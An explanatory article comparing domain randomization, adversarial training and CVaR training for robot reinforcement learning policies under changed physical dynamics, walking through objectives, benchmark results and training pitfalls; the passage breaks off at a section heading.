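# Domain Randomization, Adversarial Training and CVaR Training Compared: What Benchmarks Show About Transfer to Changed Dynamics

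## What are the three training methods, and what counts as success?

Domain randomization, adversarial training and CVaR training are three ways to prepare a robot's control program for physical conditions that differ from those it was trained in. All three use reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. After each action, the program receives a number (the reward) for how well the action served its task, and it changes its behaviour to collect more reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what a robot or simulated body senses to its next action. One attempt at the task is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

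Trial and error takes a very large number of episodes, and a half-trained policy can damage the robot, so researchers often train in a simulator. At each step, the simulator computes the robot's next state from its current state, its action and the dynamics parameters, which are physical quantities such as mass, friction or motor strength. A simulator with default parameter values is called the nominal environment. Real robots rarely match those values, and their joints wear with use. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) use the term "reality gap" for the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and in the real world.

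Performance can drop abruptly when the dynamics change. In *EPOpt*, Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016) trained policies for the hopper, a simulated one-legged body that has to hop forward. They trained each policy with a single torso mass (3, 6 or 9) and then changed the mass. Even a slight change made the hopper fall over. Neural networks readily exploit regularities in a simulator, including a constant torso mass. When the mass changes, the first hop lands a little off and leaves the body in a posture that was rare in training, so the next action is likely to be worse.

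### Three objectives over one family of dynamics

Let ξ (the Greek letter xi) stand for one complete choice of dynamics parameters, say a friction and a mass. Let Ξ stand for the uncertainty set, which contains every ξ that the policy should withstand. The expected return of a policy π under the dynamics ξ is

$$J(\pi,\xi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

Here r_t is the reward at step t, T is the last step of the episode, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make later rewards count less. 𝔼 is the average over all random factors, such as the starting posture. A policy has one such average for each ξ, and the three methods differ in how they reduce these averages to the single number that training maximises.

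Domain randomization uses the mean:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]$$

Training draws ξ from the probability distribution P. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, write the objective in this form and note that researchers most commonly draw ξ uniformly. A policy can score well on this objective and still fail under some values of ξ if it does well enough under others.

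Adversarial training aims at the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\xi\in\Xi}\;J(\pi,\xi)$$

This is the classical definition of a robust policy, and *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, October 2026), a large benchmark, still starts from it. The formula no longer includes the distribution P, so it doesn't matter how likely a given ξ is, only whether it belongs to Ξ. One extreme value at the edge of the set can therefore decide which policy is best.

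Nobody can try every ξ after each policy update, so adversarial training leaves the search to an opponent, often a second neural network whose reward is the negative of the policy's. In RARL, for example, the opponent applies limited forces to the simulated body. This departs from the formula, because applying a force is different from changing mass or friction. Vinitsky and colleagues point out that an opponent that can only interfere with the policy's actions can imitate only some of the dynamics the policy may later encounter.

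A second difference is when the dynamics can change. The formula describes a static adversary, which keeps ξ fixed for a whole episode. A dynamic adversary may change the dynamics at every step, after observing the state and the action. It can do everything a static adversary can, so the return a policy can guarantee against it is never higher than against a static one. Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues (2024), in *RRLS*, a benchmark suite for robust reinforcement learning, explain that the static and dynamic problems have the same solution under an idealised condition called rectangularity. This roughly means that the choice of dynamics in one state does not restrict the choice in any other state. A real leg violates this condition because its mass is the same in every posture. When the condition fails, training against a dynamic adversary may not produce the best policy for dynamics that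 are unknown but fixed.

CVaR training lies between the mean and the minimum:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big],\qquad \mathrm{CVaR}_{\alpha}(Z)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{0}^{\alpha}\mathrm{VaR}_{x}(Z)\,dx$$

The definition on the right comes from *Return Capping* (2025). Z is a random quantity, here the return as ξ varies. VaR_x, the value at risk, is the lowest return that at least a fraction x of outcomes do not exceed. The integral adds up the returns over the worst fraction α of outcomes, and dividing by α gives their average. For example, CVaR at level 0.1 is the average return over the worst tenth of outcomes.

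The objectives of domain randomization and adversarial training are both limiting cases of CVaR. At α = 1, the integral covers the whole line and the factor 1/α equals 1, so CVaR is the ordinary mean and CVaR training has the same objective as domain randomization. As α shrinks towards 0, only the lowest returns remain in the average, and CVaR approaches the minimum over Ξ, but only if P gives some probability to dynamics at or near the worst ones. In between, CVaR rises or stays level as α grows, because each increase adds returns at least as good as those already in the average.

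CVaR can also be described in terms of an imagined opponent. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents it as the expected return after a limited worst-case reweighting of the outcomes. The opponent may multiply the probability of any outcome by at most 1/α, so a smaller α gives it more power. At α = 1 it can change nothing. At α = 0.4 it can raise the probability of an outcome from 0.2 to 0.5, and as α approaches 0 it can move nearly all the probability onto the worst case.

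The "worst fraction" can refer to episodes or to dynamics. *Return Capping* ranks single episodes, so an unlucky starting posture can put an episode in the worst tenth even when the dynamics are easy. The objective of Rajeswaran and colleagues ranks dynamics by their expected return, which averages out such luck. Their algorithm, EPOpt, approximates this by ranking single episodes, one for each sampled ξ, so luck still has some effect on the ranking.

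### One set of policies, three winners

An invented example shows how much the objective matters. Three policies face the same five friction levels, all equally likely. Policy R behaves as one might expect after domain randomization, policy A after adversarial training, and policy C after CVaR training. The worst two friction levels make up a fraction α = 0.4 of the cases.

| Policy | Friction 1 | Friction 2 | Friction 3 | Friction 4 | Friction 5 | Mean | Worst case | CVaR, worst two |
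|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 100 | 95 | 90 | 80 | 20 | **77** | 20 | 50 |
| A | 62 | 62 | 61 | 60 | 55 | 60 | **55** | 57.5 |
| C | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 50 | 70.6 | 50 | **60** |

R has the best mean, A the best worst case and C the best CVaR. As α increases, the CVaR of R rises from its worst case to its mean. It is 20 at α = 0.2, where only friction 5 counts, then 50 at 0.4, about 63 at 0.6, about 71 at 0.8 and 77 at 1. A has the highest CVaR for α up to 0.3, C from 0.3 to about 0.66, and R above that.

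Without friction 5 in the test, R averages 91.25, against 61.25 for A and 75.75 for C. Its worst case is 80, against 60 and 70, and the average of its worst two is 85, against 60.5 and 72.5. R now scores highest on all three measures. Two research groups could therefore test the same policies, one with friction 5 and one without, and publish opposite conclusions about the worst case without either making a mistake.

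The ranking by mean can also flip, but it takes a larger change to the test. If the test keeps all five frictions but draws the fifth more often than the others, C overtakes R on the mean once friction 5 makes up more than about 34 percent of the episodes.

CVaR training is meant to produce a policy that falls in the middle, as C does, and some experiments show that it can. Hiraoka, Imagawa and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Options by Conditional Value at Risk Optimization*, applied it to options, which are partial policies that a controller can use for part of a task. CVaR training gave a better worst case than training for the average did. It also performed better on average than training for the worst case.

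### Domain randomization as a procedure

Researchers usually trace dynamics randomization to *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017). The paper cites similar earlier work by Antonova and colleagues, who randomized friction and latency in a simulator to teach a Baxter robot to pivot an object in its gripper. Others had randomized the appearance of simulated scenes to train vision systems.

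The designer first chooses which parameters to vary and how far. Peng and colleagues, who trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table, varied 95 parameters, including the mass of each part of the arm, the damping of each joint, the friction of the puck, the height of the table and the time between actions. The mass of an arm part ranged from a quarter of its default to four times the default, and joint damping from a fifth to twenty times.

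At the start of each episode, the program drew a new value for every parameter and held it until the episode ended, except for sensor noise and the exact length of each time step, which varied within the episode. The policy then attempted the task, and a standard reinforcement learning method updated the policy. Training took about 100 million simulated samples, or about eight hours on a cluster of 100 processor cores.

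Domain randomization adds no robustness term to the update, so it combines easily with different base algorithms (the standard methods, such as PPO, SAC or TD3, to which researchers add a robust method). It also takes little extra programming. The hard part is choosing the ranges, which requires some knowledge of how the simulator is likely to be wrong.

On the real arm, a policy trained in the nominal simulator without memory of earlier steps failed in all 10 trials, while a randomized policy, also without memory, succeeded in 67 percent of 12 trials. A randomized policy with memory succeeded in 89 percent of 28 trials. Memory helps because a policy receives no direct information about ξ and has to infer it from how the body has responded so far. The choice of which parameters to randomize also mattered. When Peng and colleagues kept the puck's friction fixed in training, success on the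 real arm fell from 89 to 48 percent.

Training does not always produce a policy that maximises its objective. Vinitsky and colleagues randomized the friction and mass of the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and tested the policy on the same ranges. Its average return was 3,864, against 5,659 for a PPO policy trained without any variation. A policy that maximised the mean return over those ranges would have scored at least as high as the PPO policy. The randomized policy did well at low friction and much worse elsewhere, which Vinitsky and colleagues attributed partly to the difficulty of the optimisation. When they moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization gave the most robust policy of those they compared. A method's poor result can therefore come from its objective or from a training run that fell short of that objective, and readers cannot tell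 which from a table of final scores.

### How researchers score a policy

After training, researchers freeze the policy and run it in a set of test environments. Zouitine and colleagues choose these environments from an even grid over the uncertainty set and run several episodes in each. They report an average score, which is the policy's mean return over all test environments, and a worst-case score, which is its return in the worst one. These scores correspond to the first two objectives, so domain randomization should do well on the average score and adversarial training on the worst-case score.

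The average and worst-case scores both depend on the grid. For the half-cheetah, Zouitine and colleagues vary friction from 0.1 to 4.0, with a nominal value of 0.4. More than nine tenths of that range lies above the nominal value, so the average score mostly measures how the policy performs when friction is too high. The worst-case score rests on a few episodes at a single grid point, and adding points to the grid can lower this score but cannot raise it. Rajeswaran and colleagues avoid relying on a single point by using the 10th percentile of returns as a stand-in for the worst case.

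Some studies report success rates instead of returns. Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, scored the hopper and the half-cheetah by the share of episodes in which the body walked 20 metres. A success rate is easy to read and stays comparable when a heavier body changes the reward for reasons unrelated to skill. However, the choice of threshold can change which method ranks best. If a return of 50 counts as success in the five-friction example, A and C succeed at every friction and R at four of five. If success requires 75, R still succeeds at four, but C succeeds at only three and A at none.

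### Inside and outside the trained range

A policy may be tested on dynamics within the range it was trained on (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). Packer and colleagues designed their benchmark around this distinction, with three versions of each of six tasks. One version has fixed nominal dynamics, one draws the parameters from a range around the nominal values, and one draws them from bands just outside that range. For the half-cheetah's motor strength, the nominal factor is 0.90, the inner range is 0.70 to 1.10, and the outer bands are 0.50 to 0.70 and 1.10 to 1.30.

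Averaged over the six tasks, PPO succeeded in 78.2 percent of episodes when trained and tested on nominal dynamics, and in 70.6 percent when trained and tested on the inner range. Its average extrapolation score was 48.4 percent, but its score on the hopper was only 10.4 percent.

The drop is unsurprising, but its size needs careful interpretation. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on nominal dynamics would struggle in the inner range and fail in the outer bands. Their extrapolation score is also a geometric mean of three success rates, two of which come from policies trained only on nominal dynamics. Only the third, from training on the inner range and testing on the outer bands, measures how well policies trained with randomization perform outside their training range.

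The same test can lie inside the training range for one method and outside it for another. Vinitsky and colleagues tested all their policies on changed masses and frictions. The first set of tests covered the range on which the domain-randomized policy had trained. It probably lay outside the training range of the adversarially trained policies, which had trained only against an opponent that added to their actions. Even for the randomized policy, the range of each parameter does not fully describe the training conditions. A second set of tests gave high friction to some parts of the body and low friction to others. Each value lay at the edge of the trained range, but the combination was new because the policy had always trained with one friction factor for the whole body.

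### Changed bodies, false readings and the real world

Robustness research also covers perturbed inputs, a problem that is easy to confuse with changed dynamics. Schott and colleagues separate the two, and Chen and colleagues express the difference in formulas. Under a dynamics shift, the same state and executed action lead to a different next state, as when a robot steps from carpet onto ice. Under an observation shift, the dynamics stay the same but the policy acts on a false reading, as when a tilt sensor reports that a leaning robot is upright. Training against false readings teaches a policy to distrust or smooth its inputs, which may not help on ice. Zouitine and colleagues therefore treat attacks on observations as a separate family of problems.

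Disturbing a policy's actions is closer to changing the dynamics. If an opponent adds a small torque to each motor command, the body responds differently to the policy's commands, much as it would with a stronger or weaker motor. Studies of changed dynamics often include such disturbances, and some also add sensor noise, as Peng and colleagues did in training.

"Transfer" in this literature usually means transfer from one simulated setting to another. Rajeswaran and colleagues, Packer and colleagues, and Zouitine and colleagues all trained and tested in simulators, and Chen and colleagues ran their 273 test configurations in simulators too. Vinitsky and colleagues left real-world transfer to future work. Simulated tests are easy to repeat and give full control over ξ, and comparing methods requires both. But they don't always predict performance on hardware. In Peng and colleagues' work,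 the policy trained without randomization succeeded in 51 percent of episodes in a simulator with randomized dynamics but failed all 10 trials on the real arm.

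## Does CVaR training beat ordinary training on randomized dynamics?

CVaR training at α = 1 has the same objective as domain randomization, so a researcher can compare the two by running one program twice and changing only the share of episodes it learns from. Rajeswaran and colleagues did this in 2016 with their algorithm EPOpt. On the hopper, CVaR training more than doubled the return in bad conditions and lowered the mean return by about 5 percent. In 2018 Packer and colleagues ran the first independent test, on six tasks and with two base algorithms, PPO and A2C. EPOpt did better than plain training on randomized dynamics when built on PPO, but it barely learned when built on A2C.

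### How EPOpt works

EPOpt sits on top of a policy gradient method. Such a method runs the current policy for a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy so that actions with good results become more likely. Rajeswaran and colleagues used TRPO, a predecessor of PPO that limits how far the policy can move in one update. Each round of training has five steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of dynamics parameters from the distribution P.
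2. Run the current policy for one episode, of up to 1,000 steps, in each of the 240 simulators.
3. Sort the episodes by return and find the threshold below which the worst fraction α lies. (The paper writes ε for α.)
4. Discard every episode above the threshold. At α = 0.1, 24 episodes remain.
5. Update the policy with TRPO, using only the remaining episodes.

The paper describes this as a form of adversarial training because simulators in which the policy does badly get more weight. But EPOpt has no opponent that learns. It finds those simulators only by sorting the episodes by return.

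Training was unstable when α was small from the start. A policy learns mostly what to avoid from the worst episodes, and early in training it also needs examples of what to do. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore began with α = 1 and switched to the smaller value later, after 100 of 200 rounds in their main comparison. EPOpt also needs a baseline, an estimate of the expected return at each point of an episode, which the update compares with the actual return. In ordinary training the baseline only reduces noise, but earlier theory had shown that the CVaR gradient is biased without it. When the researchers removed it, performance fell quickly after the switch to α = 0.1.

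An optional second stage runs the policy in the target environment, compares the resulting motion with the simulator's predictions, and shifts P towards parameters that explain the data. In one simulated test, the target's parameters were far from those P made likely, and the procedure found a good hopper policy after 11 target episodes. Packer and colleagues did not use this stage because their benchmark allows no learning at test time.

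### What CVaR training gained on the hopper

For the main hopper test, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied torso mass, ground friction, joint damping and joint inertia, drawing each from a truncated normal distribution. Torso mass, for example, had a mean of 6 and ranged from 3 to 9. They then tested every policy on a grid of parameter values.

| Training | Mean return | Standard deviation | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
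|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, average parameters | 1,710 | 1,140 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| α = 1 (domain randomization) | 3,224 | 1,060 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| α = 0.5 | 3,122 | 1,009 | 984 | 1,196 | 3,430 |
| α = 0.2 | 3,097 | 665 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| α = 0.1 | 3,063 | 579 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| α = 0.05 | 2,889 | 502 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomization alone nearly doubled the mean. Lowering α from 1 to 0.1 then reduced the mean by 161 points and raised the 10th percentile by almost 1,500, which is the tradeoff the CVaR objective is designed for.

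But the benefit does not grow steadily as α falls. At α = 0.5, the mean, the median and both low percentiles were worse than under domain randomization. At α = 0.05, mean return dropped another 174 points, and the 10th percentile was lower than at α = 0.1. The paper does not report how many training runs each row is based on, so chance may explain some of these irregularities.

The test may also favour small values of α. Training drew masses from a bell-shaped distribution, so those near 3 and 9 were rare, but the test used an even grid, which counts them as much as masses near 6. CVaR training gives rare simulators more weight if the policy does badly in them. Domain randomization with uniform draws would also have trained the policy more often on extreme masses and might have closed part of the gap, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

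For the half-cheetah, Rajeswaran and colleagues varied the same four kinds of parameter, with mass again between 3 and 9 and friction between 0.3 and 0.7. They published the results as a heat map without a table. The policy trained at α = 0.1 performed well across the whole range, but the heat map does not allow a precise comparison with α = 1.

The EPOpt paper also reports a hopper policy trained with the mass fixed at 6 while friction, damping and inertia varied. This policy still worked across a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when mass was varied too. Training on variation in the other three parameters therefore gave partial protection against changes in mass. The test compared EPOpt only with training on a single simulator, so the protection may have come from the randomization rather than the focus on bad episodes.

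### An independent test on six tasks

Packer and colleagues used the hopper, the half-cheetah and four classic control problems: balancing a pole on a cart, driving an underpowered car up a hill, swinging up a two-link pendulum (the acrobot), and holding a single pendulum upright. They built a version of EPOpt and a version of RL² on each of two base algorithms, PPO and A2C (advantage actor-critic). A2C trains a policy together with a second network that predicts returns.

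RL² gives the policy a memory that lasts for two episodes with the same parameters, so the policy can infer what kind of body it has and adapt. EPOpt instead trains for a single behavior that suits every body.

The researchers trained each method for 15,000 episodes on each version of each task, then tested it on 1,000 episodes. They ran PPO, A2C and EPOpt with a feed-forward network and again with a recurrent network, which adds memory. They repeated the whole search over training settings five times.

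Training plain PPO or A2C on the random version of a task is domain randomization, although the paper calls these algorithms "vanilla". Its interpolation score therefore compares CVaR training with domain randomization.

That score is the success rate after training and testing on the random version, and the default score is its counterpart for nominal dynamics. The extrapolation score combines three success rates s:

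$$\text{Extrapolation}=\left(s_{\text{nominal}\to\text{random}}\times s_{\text{nominal}\to\text{extreme}}\times s_{\text{random}\to\text{extreme}}\right)^{1/3}$$

The arrow leads from the training version to the test version. Averaged over the six tasks, the scores in percent were as follows, with the standard deviation over the five repetitions:

| Method | Network | Default | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
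|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2C | feed-forward | 78.1 ± 6.1 | 76.6 ± 1.5 | **63.7** ± 2.1 |
| A2C | recurrent | 81.3 ± 3.5 | 72.2 ± 3.0 | 60.8 ± 2.8 |
| PPO | feed-forward | 78.2 ± 1.5 | 70.6 ± 6.7 | 48.4 ± 3.2 |
| PPO | recurrent | 26.5 ± 9.7 | 41.0 ± 6.6 | 21.6 ± 10.1 |
| EPOpt-A2C | feed-forward | 2.5 ± 2.9 | 7.7 ± 0.6 | 2.4 ± 1.6 |
| EPOpt-A2C | recurrent | 9.9 ± 1.1 | 20.9 ± 1.4 | 5.4 ± 0.2 |
| EPOpt-PPO | feed-forward | **85.4** ± 8.1 | **85.2** ± 6.6 | 59.3 ± 5.8 |
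| EPOpt-PPO | recurrent | 5.5 ± 5.7 | 15.4 ± 3.9 | 10.0 ± 7.4 |
| RL²-A2C | recurrent | 45.8 ± 6.7 | 46.3 ± 4.7 | 33.5 ± 4.6 |
| RL²-PPO | recurrent | 22.2 ± 4.5 | 29.9 ± 9.0 | 21.4 ± 4.4 |

With a feed-forward network, EPOpt raised PPO's interpolation score by almost 15 points. The results for each task show where the gain came from:

| Task | PPO, interpolation | EPOpt-PPO, interpolation | PPO, extrapolation | EPOpt-PPO, extrapolation |
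|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on cart | 100.0 | 99.5 | 86.2 | 73.6 |
| Car on hill | 84.1 | 84.9 | 90.2 | 87.4 |
| Acrobot | 72.8 | 69.2 | 64.9 | 65.1 |
| Pendulum | 31.8 | 77.3 | 0.0 | 54.7 |
| Half-cheetah | 95.0 | 99.3 | 38.5 | 53.4 |
| Hopper | 39.7 | 80.8 | 10.4 | 21.4 |

The pendulum and hopper tasks account for 99 percent of EPOpt's interpolation gain over PPO. On the other four tasks, EPOpt's score differed from PPO's by an average of 0.2 points.

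The pendulum result provides little evidence about robustness. Plain PPO never succeeded there even on nominal dynamics, where EPOpt-PPO succeeded every time. Changed dynamics cannot explain that difference, but other differences in training might. EPOpt-PPO collected 100 whole episodes before each update, while plain PPO used pieces of 128 to 512 steps. The researchers also searched higher learning rates for EPOpt-PPO. Because EPOpt used α = 1 for its first 100 rounds, 10,000 of its 15,000 episodes amounted to domain randomization in large batches. A run of EPOpt-PPO with α = 1 throughout would have shown how much of the gain came from CVaR, but the table does not include one.

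The hopper is better evidence because plain PPO learned the nominal task there, with 85.5 percent success. EPOpt-PPO did twice as well as PPO on randomized dynamics, but it was less dependable. It averaged 58.6 percent on the nominal hopper, with a standard deviation of 47.5 points, which is about what three successful runs and two complete failures would give.

The extrapolation score is a poor test of CVaR training because EPOpt's 100 simulators are identical in the two parts that involve nominal training. Sorting the episodes there can only pick out unlucky ones, not difficult dynamics.

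Extreme settings are not always harder. In MountainCar, several methods scored better on extrapolation than on interpolation. Packer and colleagues traced this to extreme settings where a strong push carries the car up the hill easily.

Their measure of success also leaves out one drawback of robustness, because covering the required 20 metres slowly counts the same as covering them fast. Half-cheetahs trained on varied dynamics leaned forward and took short, stiff steps, which made them harder to topple but slower.

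### Why the paper's two versions disagree

The first version of the paper concludes that the plain algorithms and their EPOpt variants interpolated successfully, while a later version concludes that plain algorithms generalise better than the specialised methods. The change does not seem to come from new CVaR training results, since the hopper scores are identical in the two versions, as are EPOpt-PPO's scores on the half-cheetah. The later version adds an experiment on RL² in which the memory lasts for one or five episodes instead of two. RL²-A2C's interpolation score fell as it had more time to adapt, from 65.2 percent with one episode to 46.3 with two and 41.1 with five.

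EPOpt-PPO with a feed-forward network has the highest interpolation score, which supports the first version's conclusion. Two other results in the same table support the later version's conclusion: EPOpt improved only one of the four combinations of base algorithm and network, and plain A2C has the highest extrapolation score.

Someone choosing a method would probably compare the best configuration of each. In that comparison, EPOpt-PPO scores 85.2 percent on interpolation and plain A2C scores 76.6 percent, but plain A2C leads by more than 4 points on extrapolation.

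The average over all combinations instead indicates how likely EPOpt is to help when added to an arbitrary algorithm. The results in the table are discouraging, mainly because EPOpt-A2C failed to learn. Packer and colleagues do not explain that failure. One likely cause is too few policy updates. At 100 episodes per round, 15,000 episodes allow only 150 rounds, whereas plain A2C updates its policy every 5 to 15 steps. If that is the cause, EPOpt-A2C would also have failed at α = 1, so its scores are not evidence against the CVaR objective.

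### Why learning from the worst episodes can stall

CVaR training has weaknesses of its own, though, and Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, analysed them. They start from the standard estimate of the CVaR gradient, the direction in which the update moves the policy:

$$\nabla \hat J_\alpha=\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[R_i\le \hat q_\alpha]\,(R_i-\hat q_\alpha)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

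N is the number of episodes in the batch, R_i is the return of episode i, and q̂_α is the return threshold for the worst fraction α of episodes. The factor **1**[…] is 1 for episodes at or below the threshold and 0 for others. The last sum is the direction that makes the actions of episode i more likely.

With 400 episodes per batch, the method uses only 20 at α = 0.05 or four at α = 0.01 and discards the rest. An average over so few episodes is noisy, so the direction of the update can change a great deal from one batch to the next.

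The factor R_i − q̂_α causes a less obvious problem. It is negative or zero for every remaining episode, so each update can only make the actions in those episodes less likely. If all the remaining episodes have the same return, the factor is zero and the policy stops changing. Greenberg and colleagues call this "blindness to success", because the batch may contain better episodes that the update doesn't use.

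This happens when a fraction β of all episodes ends with the same lowest return and β is larger than α. The paper proves that the probability of escaping within n updates is then at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

With batches of 400 episodes, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, meaning that a quarter of the episodes fail in the same way, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million.

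Two tasks in the 2018 benchmark can produce such ties. The car on the hill loses one point per step for up to 200 steps, so every failed episode returns −200. In the acrobot task, every failed episode returns −500. If more than a tenth of episodes still fail when EPOpt switches to α = 0.1, all the episodes it keeps have the same return. EPOpt's update differs in detail from the formula above, so it may not be exactly zero, but it has little to learn from. On the nominal car task, EPOpt-PPO averaged 74.4 percent success with a standard deviation of 37.9 points, roughly what one failed run in five would produce. Plain PPO reached almost 100 percent. Ties could explain EPOpt-PPO's result, but Packer and colleagues did not check for them.

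Greenberg and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a maze with a short and a long path to the target. In 20 percent of episodes, a guard on the short path demands a payment that averages 32 points. The short path has the better mean, since the expected payment is 6.4 points. But in the worst 5 percent of trips along it, the payment averages about 76 points, so the long path has the better CVaR. With standard CVaR training, the policy never learned to take the long path. At one stage it took that path in up to half of the training episodes, but none of these ranked among the worst 5 percent. In most updates, the worst episodes had reached neither the guard nor the target, and all had a return of −32.

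### Remedies

The remedy in the paper combines two changes. One of them, soft risk, starts training at α = 1 and lowers α linearly to its final value over the first 80 percent of training. EPOpt's early rounds at α = 1 serve the same purpose, but EPOpt then switches to the final α abruptly.

The other change is to train the policy more often on conditions that lead to low returns. After each batch, the program shifts the distribution of training conditions towards those in the episodes with the lowest returns, typically the worst fifth. It draws 80 percent of the next batch from the shifted distribution and the rest from the original, in case the difficult conditions change as the policy improves. Each episode is then weighted to correct for the change in how often its conditions occur. Perfect sampling would reduce the variance of the gradient to at most α times its former value, or a twentieth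 at α = 0.05, but real samplers reduce it less.

In the maze, only the combination of the two changes, called CeSoR, learned the long path. With the sampler alone, training stalled, as it did with standard CVaR training. Soft risk alone led to the short path, and so did starting from a policy trained for the mean. EPOpt's early rounds also train for the mean. This may help where good average behaviour and cautious behaviour are similar, as they perhaps are for a hopper that mainly has to stay upright, but it may hurt where the two require different strategies.

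CeSoR also did better in a simulated driving task, where a car had to follow an erratic lead car closely without hitting it. It cut the average cost of the worst 1 percent of episodes (α = 0.01) by 28 percent compared with the other methods. Standard CVaR training did worse than ordinary training even on CVaR, the quantity it optimizes.

In a third task, a policy rented servers to handle user requests that occasionally surged. The policy from ordinary training settled on four servers and handled surges badly, while the one from standard CVaR training rented eight at all times. The CeSoR policy kept five and added more when needed.

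*Return Capping* (2025) instead keeps every episode but lowers any return above a cap to that cap.

The tests of CeSoR did not measure transfer to changed dynamics. Its maze, driving and server policies were tested on the original distribution of training conditions. The method should suit randomized dynamics, because it needs control over the training conditions, which a simulator provides. But the 28 percent gain came in driving tests where the lead car braked and turned suddenly, and a change in mass or friction may affect a policy differently.

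### The worst fraction of what?

A low return can come from the dynamics or from other causes, such as the starting state, so CVaR training behaves differently depending on whether it ranks dynamics or single episodes. EPOpt ranks single episodes as a stand-in for ranking dynamics, but the two rankings can disagree. Suppose a robot meets a rough floor in half of its episodes and a smooth floor in the other half. On the rough floor it always scores 50. On the smooth floor it scores 100 or 20 with equal probability, depending on its starting posture. The rough floor has the lower average score, 50 compared with 60, but the lowest-scoring episodes all happen on the smooth floor.

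At α = 0.5, CVaR over dynamics is the lower of the two floors' average returns, which are 50 on the rough floor and 60 on the smooth one, so it is 50. CVaR over single episodes averages all the episodes that return 20 and half of those that return 50, which gives 35. If we trained on this second measure, half of the episodes we kept would be unlucky starts on the smooth floor. On the smooth floor alone, returns vary only by chance, and the CVaR over episodes is 20. Returns also vary only by chance when EPOpt is trained on nominal dynamics.

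Running several episodes per simulator and averaging the returns comes closer to ranking dynamics, but it uses up data quickly. At ten episodes per simulator, 240 episodes cover only 24 simulators, and α = 0.1 keeps two or three of them.

Exploration adds more noise, because the policy chooses its actions partly at random during training. An episode may rank among the worst because of a poor random action, even under easy conditions. Greenberg and colleagues designed CeSoR around this distinction between harsh conditions and poor actions. Its sampler selects harsh conditions, while soft risk lets the policy learn from the episodes that went well in them.

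CVaR can also apply to model uncertainty at each step, as in RAMU, a method for training under safety limits. Each update uses several possible next states, each from a different guess about the dynamics, and averages only the worst fraction α of their estimated values. Because this happens at every step, the caution accumulates. If one guess in ten is bad, training at α = 0.1 treats the bad guess as true every time, although the probability of that over ten independent draws is one in ten billion. CVaR over dynamics at the same α would use the worst tenth of simulators, each with its parameters fixed for the whole episode. So even when two papers both report α = 0.1, the per-step version is closer to a dynamic adversary and the version over dynamics is closer to a static one.

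## Does an adversary prepare a policy better than random variation?

Neither adversarial training nor domain randomization is better on every benchmark. In the 2020 comparison by Vinitsky and colleagues, randomization beat a single learned adversary on the hopper and on the ant, a simulated four-legged body, but lost to it on the half-cheetah. Training against several adversaries at once nearly matched randomization on the hopper's held-out tests and extended the adversarial lead on the half-cheetah. The comparison builds on RARL and action-robust training. Both had beaten ordinary training, but their original papers did not compare them with randomization.

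### How RARL trains two players

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea in control theory that an error in the simulator acts on the body much like an extra force. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a force at the contact point that opposes the motion. A policy that withstands well-chosen forces might therefore also withstand changed friction or mass, without anyone having to list in advance every parameter that could change.

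RARL trains two neural networks, the policy and an adversary. At every step, the adversary observes the same state as the policy and applies forces to certain body parts. The designer chooses these parts and limits the size of the forces. The adversary pushes the foot of the hopper, and the torso and both feet of the half-cheetah.

Training alternates between two blocks. In the first, both players act in the simulator, and TRPO updates the policy while the adversary stays fixed. In the second, TRPO updates the adversary while the policy stays fixed. Without the second block, the policy could learn to counter just one fixed pattern of forces. Pinto and colleagues trained for 500 rounds on most tasks.

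The adversary learned to apply forces that made physical sense. While the hopper was in the air, the adversary pushed horizontally against its motion. When the foot was on the ground, the adversary counteracted gravity, which reduced friction and had much the same effect as a slippery floor.

Pinto and colleagues present RARL as another way to find the worst fraction of outcomes, which CVaR training uses. The limit on the adversary's force takes the place of α, with a stronger adversary corresponding to a smaller fraction. But no formula converts a force limit into a value of α, and very large forces make learning unstable.

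The researchers trained 50 RARL policies per task from different random starting points and compared them with policies trained by TRPO alone. Without any disturbance, the best RARL policy scored 5,444 on the half-cheetah, against 5,093 for the best TRPO policy. On the hopper the two were about equal, with 3,590 for RARL and 3,614 for TRPO. When the researchers changed the torso mass, the friction, or both, RARL kept more of its return in most combinations, but the paper gives these results only as graphs and heat maps.

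Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with TRPO trained in the nominal environment. They discuss EPOpt but did not run it, and they trained no policy on randomized mass or friction. Their tests therefore show that training with a force-applying adversary protects a policy better than training without variation, but not whether it does better than random draws of mass and friction, or even random forces. Zouitine and colleagues later included RARL in their benchmark suite.

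### Adversaries that act through the motors

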